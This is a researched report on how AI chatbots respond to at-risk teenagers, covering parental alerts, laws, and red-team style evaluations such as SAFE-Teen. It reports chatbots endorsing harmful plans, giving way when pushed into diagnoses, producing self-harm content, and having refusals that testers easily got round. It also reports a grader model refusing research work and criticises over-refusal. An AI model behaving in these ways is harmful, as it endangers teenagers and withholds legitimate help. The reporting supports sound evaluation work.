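The press-3 option on the 988 line was unavailable for more than 14 months, and during that time a chatbot with an outdated list could have sent a gay 16-year-old to it. The general 988 line stayed open throughout, but a boy who pressed 3 and found nothing there might not have tried again. The option is now back, but a chatbot whose list dates from the closure may not mention it. The need is large. LaForge and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 41% of LGBTQ high-school students had seriously considered suicide,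 compared with 13% of heterosexual students.

### How OpenAI alerts parents

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced alerts for parents who have linked their accounts with their teenagers', a feature it had announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. An automated system checks conversations for signs of self-harm or suicidal thoughts and sends flagged ones to specially trained staff, according to *ChatGPT’s New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm* (Jackson, 2025).

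According to HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025), if the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and push alert, unless the parents have opted out. OpenAI tells them in general terms that their teenager may have written about suicide or self-harm, without quoting the chat. At launch, OpenAI expected alerts to arrive within hours and said it was trying to shorten the delay. That may be soon enough for a teenager who has been getting worse for weeks, but one who may act tonight still needs the chatbot to help her reach someone immediately.

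Human review matters because serious risk is rare in any one week, so most of the teenagers a detector flags can be false alarms. Ajmani and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of active users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If that rate held among 100,000 teenagers with linked accounts, 150 would be at risk. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag 135 teenagers who were at risk and about 1,000 who were not. Reviewers can remove many of those false alarms, but strangers would then read private messages from about 1,000 teenagers who were not at risk.

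OpenAI accepts that some false alarms will still reach parents. Missed alerts are also a problem. *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that a watchdog tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that it did not alert parents to talk of self-harm and suicide.

### For and against telling a parent

A parent can remove dangerous items from the house, stay with a child overnight and take the child to a doctor in the morning, none of which a chatbot can do. But parents may not know that anything is wrong, and it is hard to tell a bereaved mother like Megan Garcia that a company was right to keep her child's conversations with a chatbot from her.

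If teenagers expect an alert, though, some may say nothing. One man interviewed by LaForge and colleagues said that when he was younger he would have been afraid of being "caught as being suicidal" by his mother or school. Another chose to text because his parents would have heard him on the phone. Fear of an alert can affect everyone who knows the system exists, but an alert can help only when a teenager discloses a risk. Nobody has measured how many teenagers hide suicidal thoughts from a chatbot for this reason, or switch to one without alerts.

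Some teenagers are at risk from their parents. One of Ajmani's respondents, in an area they described as homophobic, was distressed about being LGBTQ and was not out to family or friends. Alerting the parents of a teenager like this could force the teenager to come out. If a girl's stepfather is hitting her, an alert to the household could lead to another beating.

A human reviewer might recognise these dangers, but only if the company shows them earlier messages as well as the flagged exchange. A reviewer who learns of violence at home should contact child protection services or a safe adult instead of the parents.

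The case for alerts is strongest when the danger is serious and the parent is safe. A company could explain before any crisis what would trigger an alert, and let the teenager name another adult, such as an aunt, to receive it. When there is time, the company could also tell the teenager before it contacts anyone, as doctors normally do. The teenager could then say that the parent is dangerous, or tell the parent herself.

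### Evidence from school monitoring

Schools have longer experience with this kind of alert. Many American districts use software such as Gaggle to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices. A 2025 Associated Press analysis found that the software flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials decided that almost two-thirds were not real problems, including more than 200 false alarms set off by homework.

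The remaining third may have included pupils whom nobody would otherwise have noticed. The figures don't measure how many of them the alerts helped, or how many pupils at risk the software missed. In a 2023 study, staff told RAND researchers that such software had identified pupils at risk of suicide, but the researchers found little evidence on its overall benefits and harms.

Monitoring can also reveal things unrelated to safety. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, 29% of LGBTQ students said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. That figure doesn't measure the share of students outed by monitoring, because several students can report the same incident and they may not always know how a secret got out. The finding is still a serious warning for any company that scans teenagers' chats.

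Stored alerts also create a privacy risk. In 2025, reporters from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked a school district in Washington State for records about its monitoring, and the district gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, some about depression and suicide. A chatbot company that keeps flagged conversations should limit who can open them and delete them when it no longer needs them.

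Unlike this software, a chatbot can ask a boy whether he is writing an essay or describing himself before anyone raises an alarm. But a school counsellor who receives the software's alert may know the pupil and can talk to him first, whereas OpenAI's alert goes directly to a parent.

### Calling emergency services

Emergency services are appropriate when someone may die or suffer serious injury before slower help arrives. It is often fastest for the teenager or someone in the house to call. A company that calls on her behalf needs to know where she is, and an old billing address could send an ambulance to the wrong town.

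Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2025 that the company would try to reach a suicidal minor's parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reports that the system allows notifications to law enforcement as well as parents.

An emergency call can cause harm. In the United States, calls to 911 about a mental health crisis often bring the police, and some end in arrests, injuries or shootings, according to *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises*. Crisis lines typically try to agree a safety plan with the caller first, and call emergency services only if that fails and the danger is imminent. Companies could do the same, but a chatbot has less information than a trained counsellor, so a person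 should make the final decision on whether to call whenever there is time.

### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines by their ability to meet a user's social needs through a continuing, human-like relationship. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, it could also cover some general-purpose chatbots.

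Operators must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and must publish it. The protocol has to include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also:

- tell the user that the chatbot is AI
- remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
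- take reasonable measures to stop it from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct

From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. People injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service. Operators must also remind users that they are not talking to a person. The law gives minors no separate protections and leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

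Neither law requires an alert to a parent or a direct transfer. Under draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025, if a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation and the provider would have to contact a guardian or emergency contact. That would get a human involved quickly, but a strict duty to contact a guardian would leave little room for an exception when a girl's guardian is hurting her.

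In the United States, the GUARD Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in October 2025, proposed banning AI companions for minors.

Parts of SB 243 may encourage deflection. The law exempts chatbots in video games if they discuss only the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, so a game company can avoid the law's duties by blocking those subjects. Operators must also report what they do to prohibit chatbot responses about suicidal ideation. A cautious lawyer might take that as a reason to block every answer on the subject, even an explanation of what suicidal thoughts are.

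The annual reports will include the number of times each operator referred users to a crisis service. A company could raise that number by showing a helpline link after every sad message. To judge whether the referrals work, the state would also need to know how many users followed the link and how many of them reached a counsellor.

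## How well chatbots answer teenagers in tests

Researchers test chatbots by posing as teenagers, or having a language model do so, and grading the replies, because the number of helpline referrals is a poor measure of their quality. In a test published in 2026, 18 chatbots failed 43% of the applicable safety checks across 32,555 simulated conversations. When their instructions identified the user as a teenager, they failed 25%. These instructions made them much better at avoiding romantic talk but didn't help them recognise indirect signs that a teenager might be suicidal.

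### The tests of 2025

Companies have since changed or replaced most of the chatbots that researchers tested in 2025, so the error rates from that year mostly describe older versions. The clearest result concerned companion chatbots. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 of them with 10 general-purpose chatbots. One researcher played a teenager and raised suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault and substance use with each chatbot, for a total of 75 conversations. Two paediatricians graded the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

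The general-purpose chatbots' responses were judged clinically appropriate 83% of the time, compared with 22% for the companion chatbots. General-purpose chatbots referred the teenager to a specific resource in 73% of conversations, and companions did so in 11%. The companions did worse even on empathy, with 42% of their responses getting the top rating, compared with 93% for the general-purpose chatbots. Each chatbot was tested in only three conversations, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

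Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, tested whether chatbots would oppose bad ideas. He posed as three troubled teenagers to ten chatbots acting as therapists or companions, and pressed each chatbot to support six proposals. The chatbots did so in 19 of 60 cases (32%). All ten opposed trying cocaine, but nine supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month and talk only to her AI friends. Three supported a 14-year-old boy going on a date with a 24-year-old teacher, and six did not suggest that he tell an adult about it.

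Every chatbot responded to explicit talk of suicide, but three of the ten supported the idea when the girl used a euphemism for it. Clark chose the chatbots, played the teenagers and scored the replies himself. The 32% figure also depends heavily on which six ideas he picked, so it is better evidence that the weakness exists than of how common it was.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT the same year. More than half of 1,200 prompts produced harmful content, according to The Jed Foundation's *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help*. Zuromski and colleagues report that 44% of replies to a fictional 13-year-old who self-harmed were harmful. These percentages don't reflect the severity of the harmful replies, which ranged from advice on self-harming more safely to a written suicide plan. ChatGPT also frequently gave a crisis hotline, according to the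 radio station KPUG, but testers easily got round its refusals by claiming the information was for another purpose or person.

In November 2025, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* rated the use of chatbots for mental health support an unacceptable risk to teenagers. The testers had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, with teen accounts where those existed. They saw improvement on explicit suicide and self-harm content, but failures on anxiety, depression, eating disorders, mania and psychosis. Harrison Dupré reports in *Fundamentally Unsafe* that performance fell sharply in longer conversations.

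### How SAFE-Teen works

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond after the first reply, which McBain's 30 separate questions could not show. The researchers work at Stanford and at Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Twelve American clinicians helped design the test. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about urgent danger, health advice and teenagers' relationships with the chatbot, and a second clinician checked each one for realism.

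A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. It follows the clinician's outline but adapts its wording to the chatbot's replies. At certain points the researchers copy the conversation and continue each copy with a different response from the teenager. For example, if a boy asks whether he has depression and the chatbot says it can't diagnose him, he might accept this in one copy and keep asking in another. The copies are identical up to that point, so the researchers can compare thousands of such pairs to measure how much the teenager's behaviour changes the chatbot's.

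These variations turned the 106 scenarios into 983 versions. The researchers tested 18 chatbots on them, with and without a teen-aware prompt based on OpenAI's Under-18 Principles. The prompt gave the user's age as 13 to 17. It instructed the model to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people and professionals, avoid romantic roleplay and emotional dependence, and send anyone in immediate danger to emergency or crisis help.

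Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then graded each conversation as a pass, partial pass or fail on whichever of 22 criteria applied. Fourteen criteria concern acute danger, such as suicide risk or abuse. Six concern medical and therapeutic limits, and two concern the teenager's relationship with the chatbot.

### What the prompt changed

The overall failure rate was 43.3% without the prompt and 24.9% with it. A chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, so these rates are not shares of conversations. A chatbot that replied badly to an insistent teenager failed even if it replied well to a compliant one. Each version counted separately in the comparisons between accepting and declining help, and failure rates there ranged from about 13% to 24%.

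Every chatbot did better with the prompt, but the choice of model mattered more. GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14.0% of the time without the prompt, less often than the average chatbot did with it, while Gemini 3.6 Flash failed 43.6% of the time even with the prompt. More reasoning also seems to help. With the prompt, Muse Spark 1.3 failed about 15% of the time on its minimal reasoning setting and 7.5% on its highest, so a company that gives teenagers the cheapest setting may be giving them noticeably worse replies.

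The benefit was very uneven across criteria:

| What the criterion covers | Failures without the prompt | Failures with the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Romantic or sexual relationships with the user | 26% | 5% |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 54% | 15% |
| Help with dangerous substance use | 56% | 22% |
| Indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Response to recent self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

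Some of the gains are smaller than they look. On emotional dependence, many failures became partial passes, so full passes rose only from about 4% to 18%.

The last row is relevant to the 15-year-old who says that hurting herself makes her feel better. After recent self-harm, a chatbot has to check for both injury and suicidal intent. Most of these chatbots would probably have left out at least one of the two questions at the end of the sample reply to her.

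### When the teenager says no

Chatbots often gave way when a teenager objected to a limit. Without the prompt, such objections raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points on substance misuse, 11.8 on diagnosing mental health conditions and 9.7 on medication advice. With the prompt, the increase on substance misuse shrank to 4.0 points, but remained 9.9 on mental health diagnosis and 7.7 on medication advice. In one published pair of conversations, both with the prompt, a chatbot avoided a diagnosis when the teenager accepted its answer, but when the teenager kept asking, it said by the seventh message that the teenager had depression.

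When the teenager turned down help from other people, failures increased mostly on emotional dependence, by 17.6 points without the prompt and 1.6 points with it. Without the prompt, a chatbot was apparently more likely to act as a substitute for the people whose help the teenager had refused. How openly the teenager disclosed a problem had less effect than pushing back or declining help.

### Why noticing is harder than abstaining

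Nine of the chatbots save the reasoning they write before replying, which gives some idea of where they went wrong. Sonnet 5.5 refused to read this text, so the researchers sorted it with an older model, Claude Sonnet 5.

When the reasoning did not identify a risk, 66% of the replies failed. When it identified the risk but did not plan every step the criterion required, 58% failed. When it did both, 14% failed. These figures are approximate because some of the cases in the last group may have been easier, and saved reasoning can leave out part of what influenced a reply.

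The clinicians had also marked details that should cause concern. In the opening turn, such a detail appeared in the reasoning as a safety concern in 69% of cases, appeared without being connected to a risk in 30%, and was left out in 1%.

This helps explain why the prompt worked so unevenly. To follow a rule against romantic roleplay, a chatbot only has to keep it out of its replies, but a duty to notice warning signs requires it to draw inferences and act on them. Suppose a boy mentions that he has given his guitar to his brother and has stopped bothering with his exams. Either could be ordinary. The chatbot has to connect the two, infer that he may be suicidal, and ask him about it. An instruction to put safety first helps little here, because nothing he has written looks unsafe yet.

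The results on diagnosis complicate this explanation. A ban on diagnosing is also a rule against a behaviour, yet chatbots given the prompt still failed 60% of the time on mental health diagnosis and 66% on physical diagnosis. The researchers mention romance and dependence when they describe the prompt, but not diagnosis, so a prohibition probably has to be explicit to have much effect.

Scoring may also explain part of the difference. The criterion on indirect suicide risk has no partial pass, so a small improvement would not change the result. But the romance criterion has no partial pass either, and failures on it fell by four-fifths. A prompt that listed indirect warning signs and the questions to ask might do better than a general one, and would be easy to test.

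In 6% of cases, the chatbot identified a risk in its reasoning but deliberately skipped or delayed a required step, almost always because the teenager had already refused help. Of those replies, 68% failed. Skipping a step is sometimes reasonable. For example, a girl who has twice refused to call a helpline may leave the conversation if the chatbot suggests it again, but the chatbot should still ask whether she is safe.

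### ChatGPT before and after the teen version

SAFE-Teen tested models through APIs, which lack many of the safeguards in consumer apps. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested the ChatGPT app itself. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 7 October, covers more than 4,000 prompts. Testers ran about half of them before OpenAI launched the teen version on 18 August and the rest afterwards.

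The mental health part used 390 different prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource. Testers then put these prompts to accounts registered to 13-year-olds:

| What the reply included | Before the launch | After the launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
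| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed 26% of the referrals the psychiatrists wanted. The share it gave fell from 77% to 74%, a difference of about six prompts that could easily be chance. Advice to tell a trusted adult did not count as a resource, so a reply that helped a depressed 13-year-old work out how to tell her aunt would count as a miss unless it also named a service. On prompts about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies with any resource stayed at 88%, but the share naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77%.

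The drop in questions is more troubling. Before the launch, almost every reply to the 201 prompts included at least one question, usually a safety check, but afterwards only 13% did. This agrees with SAFE-Teen's result on self-harm, although the two teams used different methods.

Replies also became about half as long but harder to read, with the reading level rising from roughly eighth grade to nearly tenth. ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in 27 of 30 replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although the experts thought none of those prompts needed one. Teenagers who get a hotline number when they ask about trouble concentrating may start to ignore such numbers.

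The Youth AI Safety Institute cannot be confident that the teen version caused these changes, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September. It also did not calculate how well its raters agreed.

ChatGPT refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual roleplay, and generally did not give self-harm methods, plans for restricting food or help with hiding self-harm. The clinical reviewers considered much of the content of its responses to users in crisis to be sound, and in some areas better than before the launch. Its advice on puberty and coming out was generally suitable for the user's age.

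But ChatGPT still talked like a friend, which OpenAI's rules were meant to curb. The institute applied the rule about feelings so strictly that it counted "I'm glad you told me" as a violation.

### The dispute over alerts and age

To test parental alerts, testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts. They then talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour, and no alert arrived. Two older accounts, on which testers had entered crisis prompts for weeks, produced four alerts in total. Two arrived before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and two arrived after the launch, within an hour of testing on those topics.

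The institute concluded that alerts depend more on a long history of sensitive conversations than on how serious a message is. OpenAI replied that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. The company says in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active. The institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for three hours and others had not.

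OpenAI's objection weakens the institute's explanation, because the older accounts had been linked for longer and also had more history. But it does not explain why the new accounts linked for more than three hours sent no alerts, or why one alert took three days. Repeating the test on accounts linked a day beforehand would resolve much of this.

Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, mentioning middle school and saying they were 13. None of the accounts moved to the teen version. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its system can take up to two weeks to estimate an age and that it applies some weaker protections in the meantime. The test was therefore too short to show that the accounts would never have switched. But a 13-year-old who gives her age on the first day could still spend two weeks with only the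 weaker protections.

OpenAI told Fried that, in its own larger data, hotline resources appeared more often for under-18s over the period. Even if so, ChatGPT could still be missing the same share of warranted referrals, because hotlines also appear more often when more teenagers raise these subjects or when the app shows them to teenagers who don't need them.

The Youth AI Safety Institute says its funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates, but that it keeps full editorial independence. ABC News reports that OpenAI funds Common Sense Media. There is little sign that the money made the institute lenient, since it rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it. An advocacy group can also gain from an alarming verdict, so the figures for each kind of reply are more useful than the overall rating.

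### What teenagers themselves report

Tests cannot show how often real teenagers get harmful replies. In the best-known survey on this, Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin asked 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about 13 kinds of harm. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* reports that nearly a third of teenagers who used chatbots said one had asked for personal information in a way that made them uncomfortable, and about 23% felt manipulated or pressured.

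Overall, 47.1% reported at least one harm. The university describes this figure as a share of users in one place and as a share of all the teenagers surveyed in another. *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) gives it as a share of users, which would make it about 28% of all the teenagers surveyed. Two other figures may also be shares of users: the 14.7% who said a chatbot had encouraged self-harm, and the 13.0%, cited by Nagata and colleagues, who reported encouragement of suicidal thoughts. If so, they equal about 9% and 8% of all the teenagers surveyed.

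Even the lower figures seem high compared with the recent tests of ChatGPT, in which it generally did not help with self-harm. But teenagers use many other chatbots, including companions, and some respondents will have been describing older versions. The survey also found that 49.2% of users, or roughly 30% of all teenagers, used chatbots for emotional support. This is unusually high; the Pew Research Center's survey found 12%.

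Boys, heterosexual teenagers and 13-year-olds were more likely to report many of the harms. The researchers call the result for heterosexual teenagers counterintuitive, because earlier studies found more online risk among LGBTQ youth. Some teenagers give outrageous answers to surveys for fun, and a few such answers can greatly inflate the figure for a rare harm. The survey's results justify examining real conversations, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many chatbots encourage suicide.

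### What simulated tests can show

SAFE-Teen is strongest for comparing how the same chatbot responds in different conditions, such as with and without a prompt, or to a teenager who accepts a limit and one who doesn't. Its failure rates are a much weaker guide to everyday use, because clinicians chose scenarios with something at stake. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, which observed real use through keystrokes, found that young people sought support for psychological symptoms relatively rarely.

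The simulated teenagers may also differ from real ones. In a blind comparison, clinicians rated the chosen simulator "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5, but no teenagers checked its messages. A simulator will keep pushing if instructed to, whereas a real teenager might close the window after the second refusal. Twenty exchanges also cannot reproduce the months of nightly conversation that families describe in the California lawsuits.

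The grading was checked better than KIDBench's, but it is still uncertain. Ten clinicians reviewed 30 conversations, with three clinicians on each. Sonnet 5.5, the judge, matched the majority view on 91% of the ratings where at least two clinicians agreed, but most of those ratings were that a criterion did not apply. Sonnet 5.5 and the majority both rated the quality of a reply in only 58 cases, and their agreement on those was 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Sonnet 5.5 also graded its own replies, because it was one of the 18 chatbots tested.

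Human graders would not remove the uncertainty, because agreement among the three clinicians was only 0.55 on the same scale. They disagreed, among other things, about how far a chatbot should go in asking about risk before it starts introducing worries the teenager didn't have. A better judge model cannot resolve that disagreement, which is close to the central one about informing minors.

Some failures are also debatable. In one published conversation, a frightened 13-year-old with a lump on the neck asks whether it is cancer. The chatbot repeatedly recommends an examination and suggests how to ask a parent for one. When the child presses for an answer, it explains that a lymph node swollen by an infection is a much more common cause at that age, and again recommends an appointment. The judge counted this as a diagnosis and failed it. Penalizing diagnoses makes sense because a chatbot cannot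 feel the lump and a reassured child might not go to the doctor. But a health leaflet could include much the same information, and failing this answer lets chatbots score better by telling the child less.

Few of the tests penalise over-refusal. Suppose a chatbot answered every message by saying it can't discuss the subject, asking whether the user is safe and giving a hotline number. It would endorse none of Clark's six proposals and produce no harmful content for the Center for Countering Digital Hate. It would supply a resource for all 201 of the prompts on which ChatGPT did so 74% of the time. On SAFE-Teen, it would satisfy most of the ten criteria that begin with "Do not". It would probably fail others, such as the one on urgent sexual health needs, but no criterion covers refusing a harmless question, such as a 15-year-old asking whether what she feels is normal.

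Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, argue that chatbots' built-in responses to distress already rely on detection, refusal and crisis referral, which may protect developers without meeting a young person's immediate needs. Companies that optimise for the existing tests could make chatbots rely on these responses even more. A fairer test would pair each risky scenario with a safe one in similar words, and count a refusal of the safe one as a failure. For example, it could pair a request for help harming oneself with a question about why people self-harm.

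None of these studies tracked what real teenagers did after reading a reply. The keystroke researchers saw real conversations but did not measure outcomes. So nobody can say how many more teenagers would get help, or how many fewer would be hurt, if a chatbot's failure rate fell from 43% to 25%.
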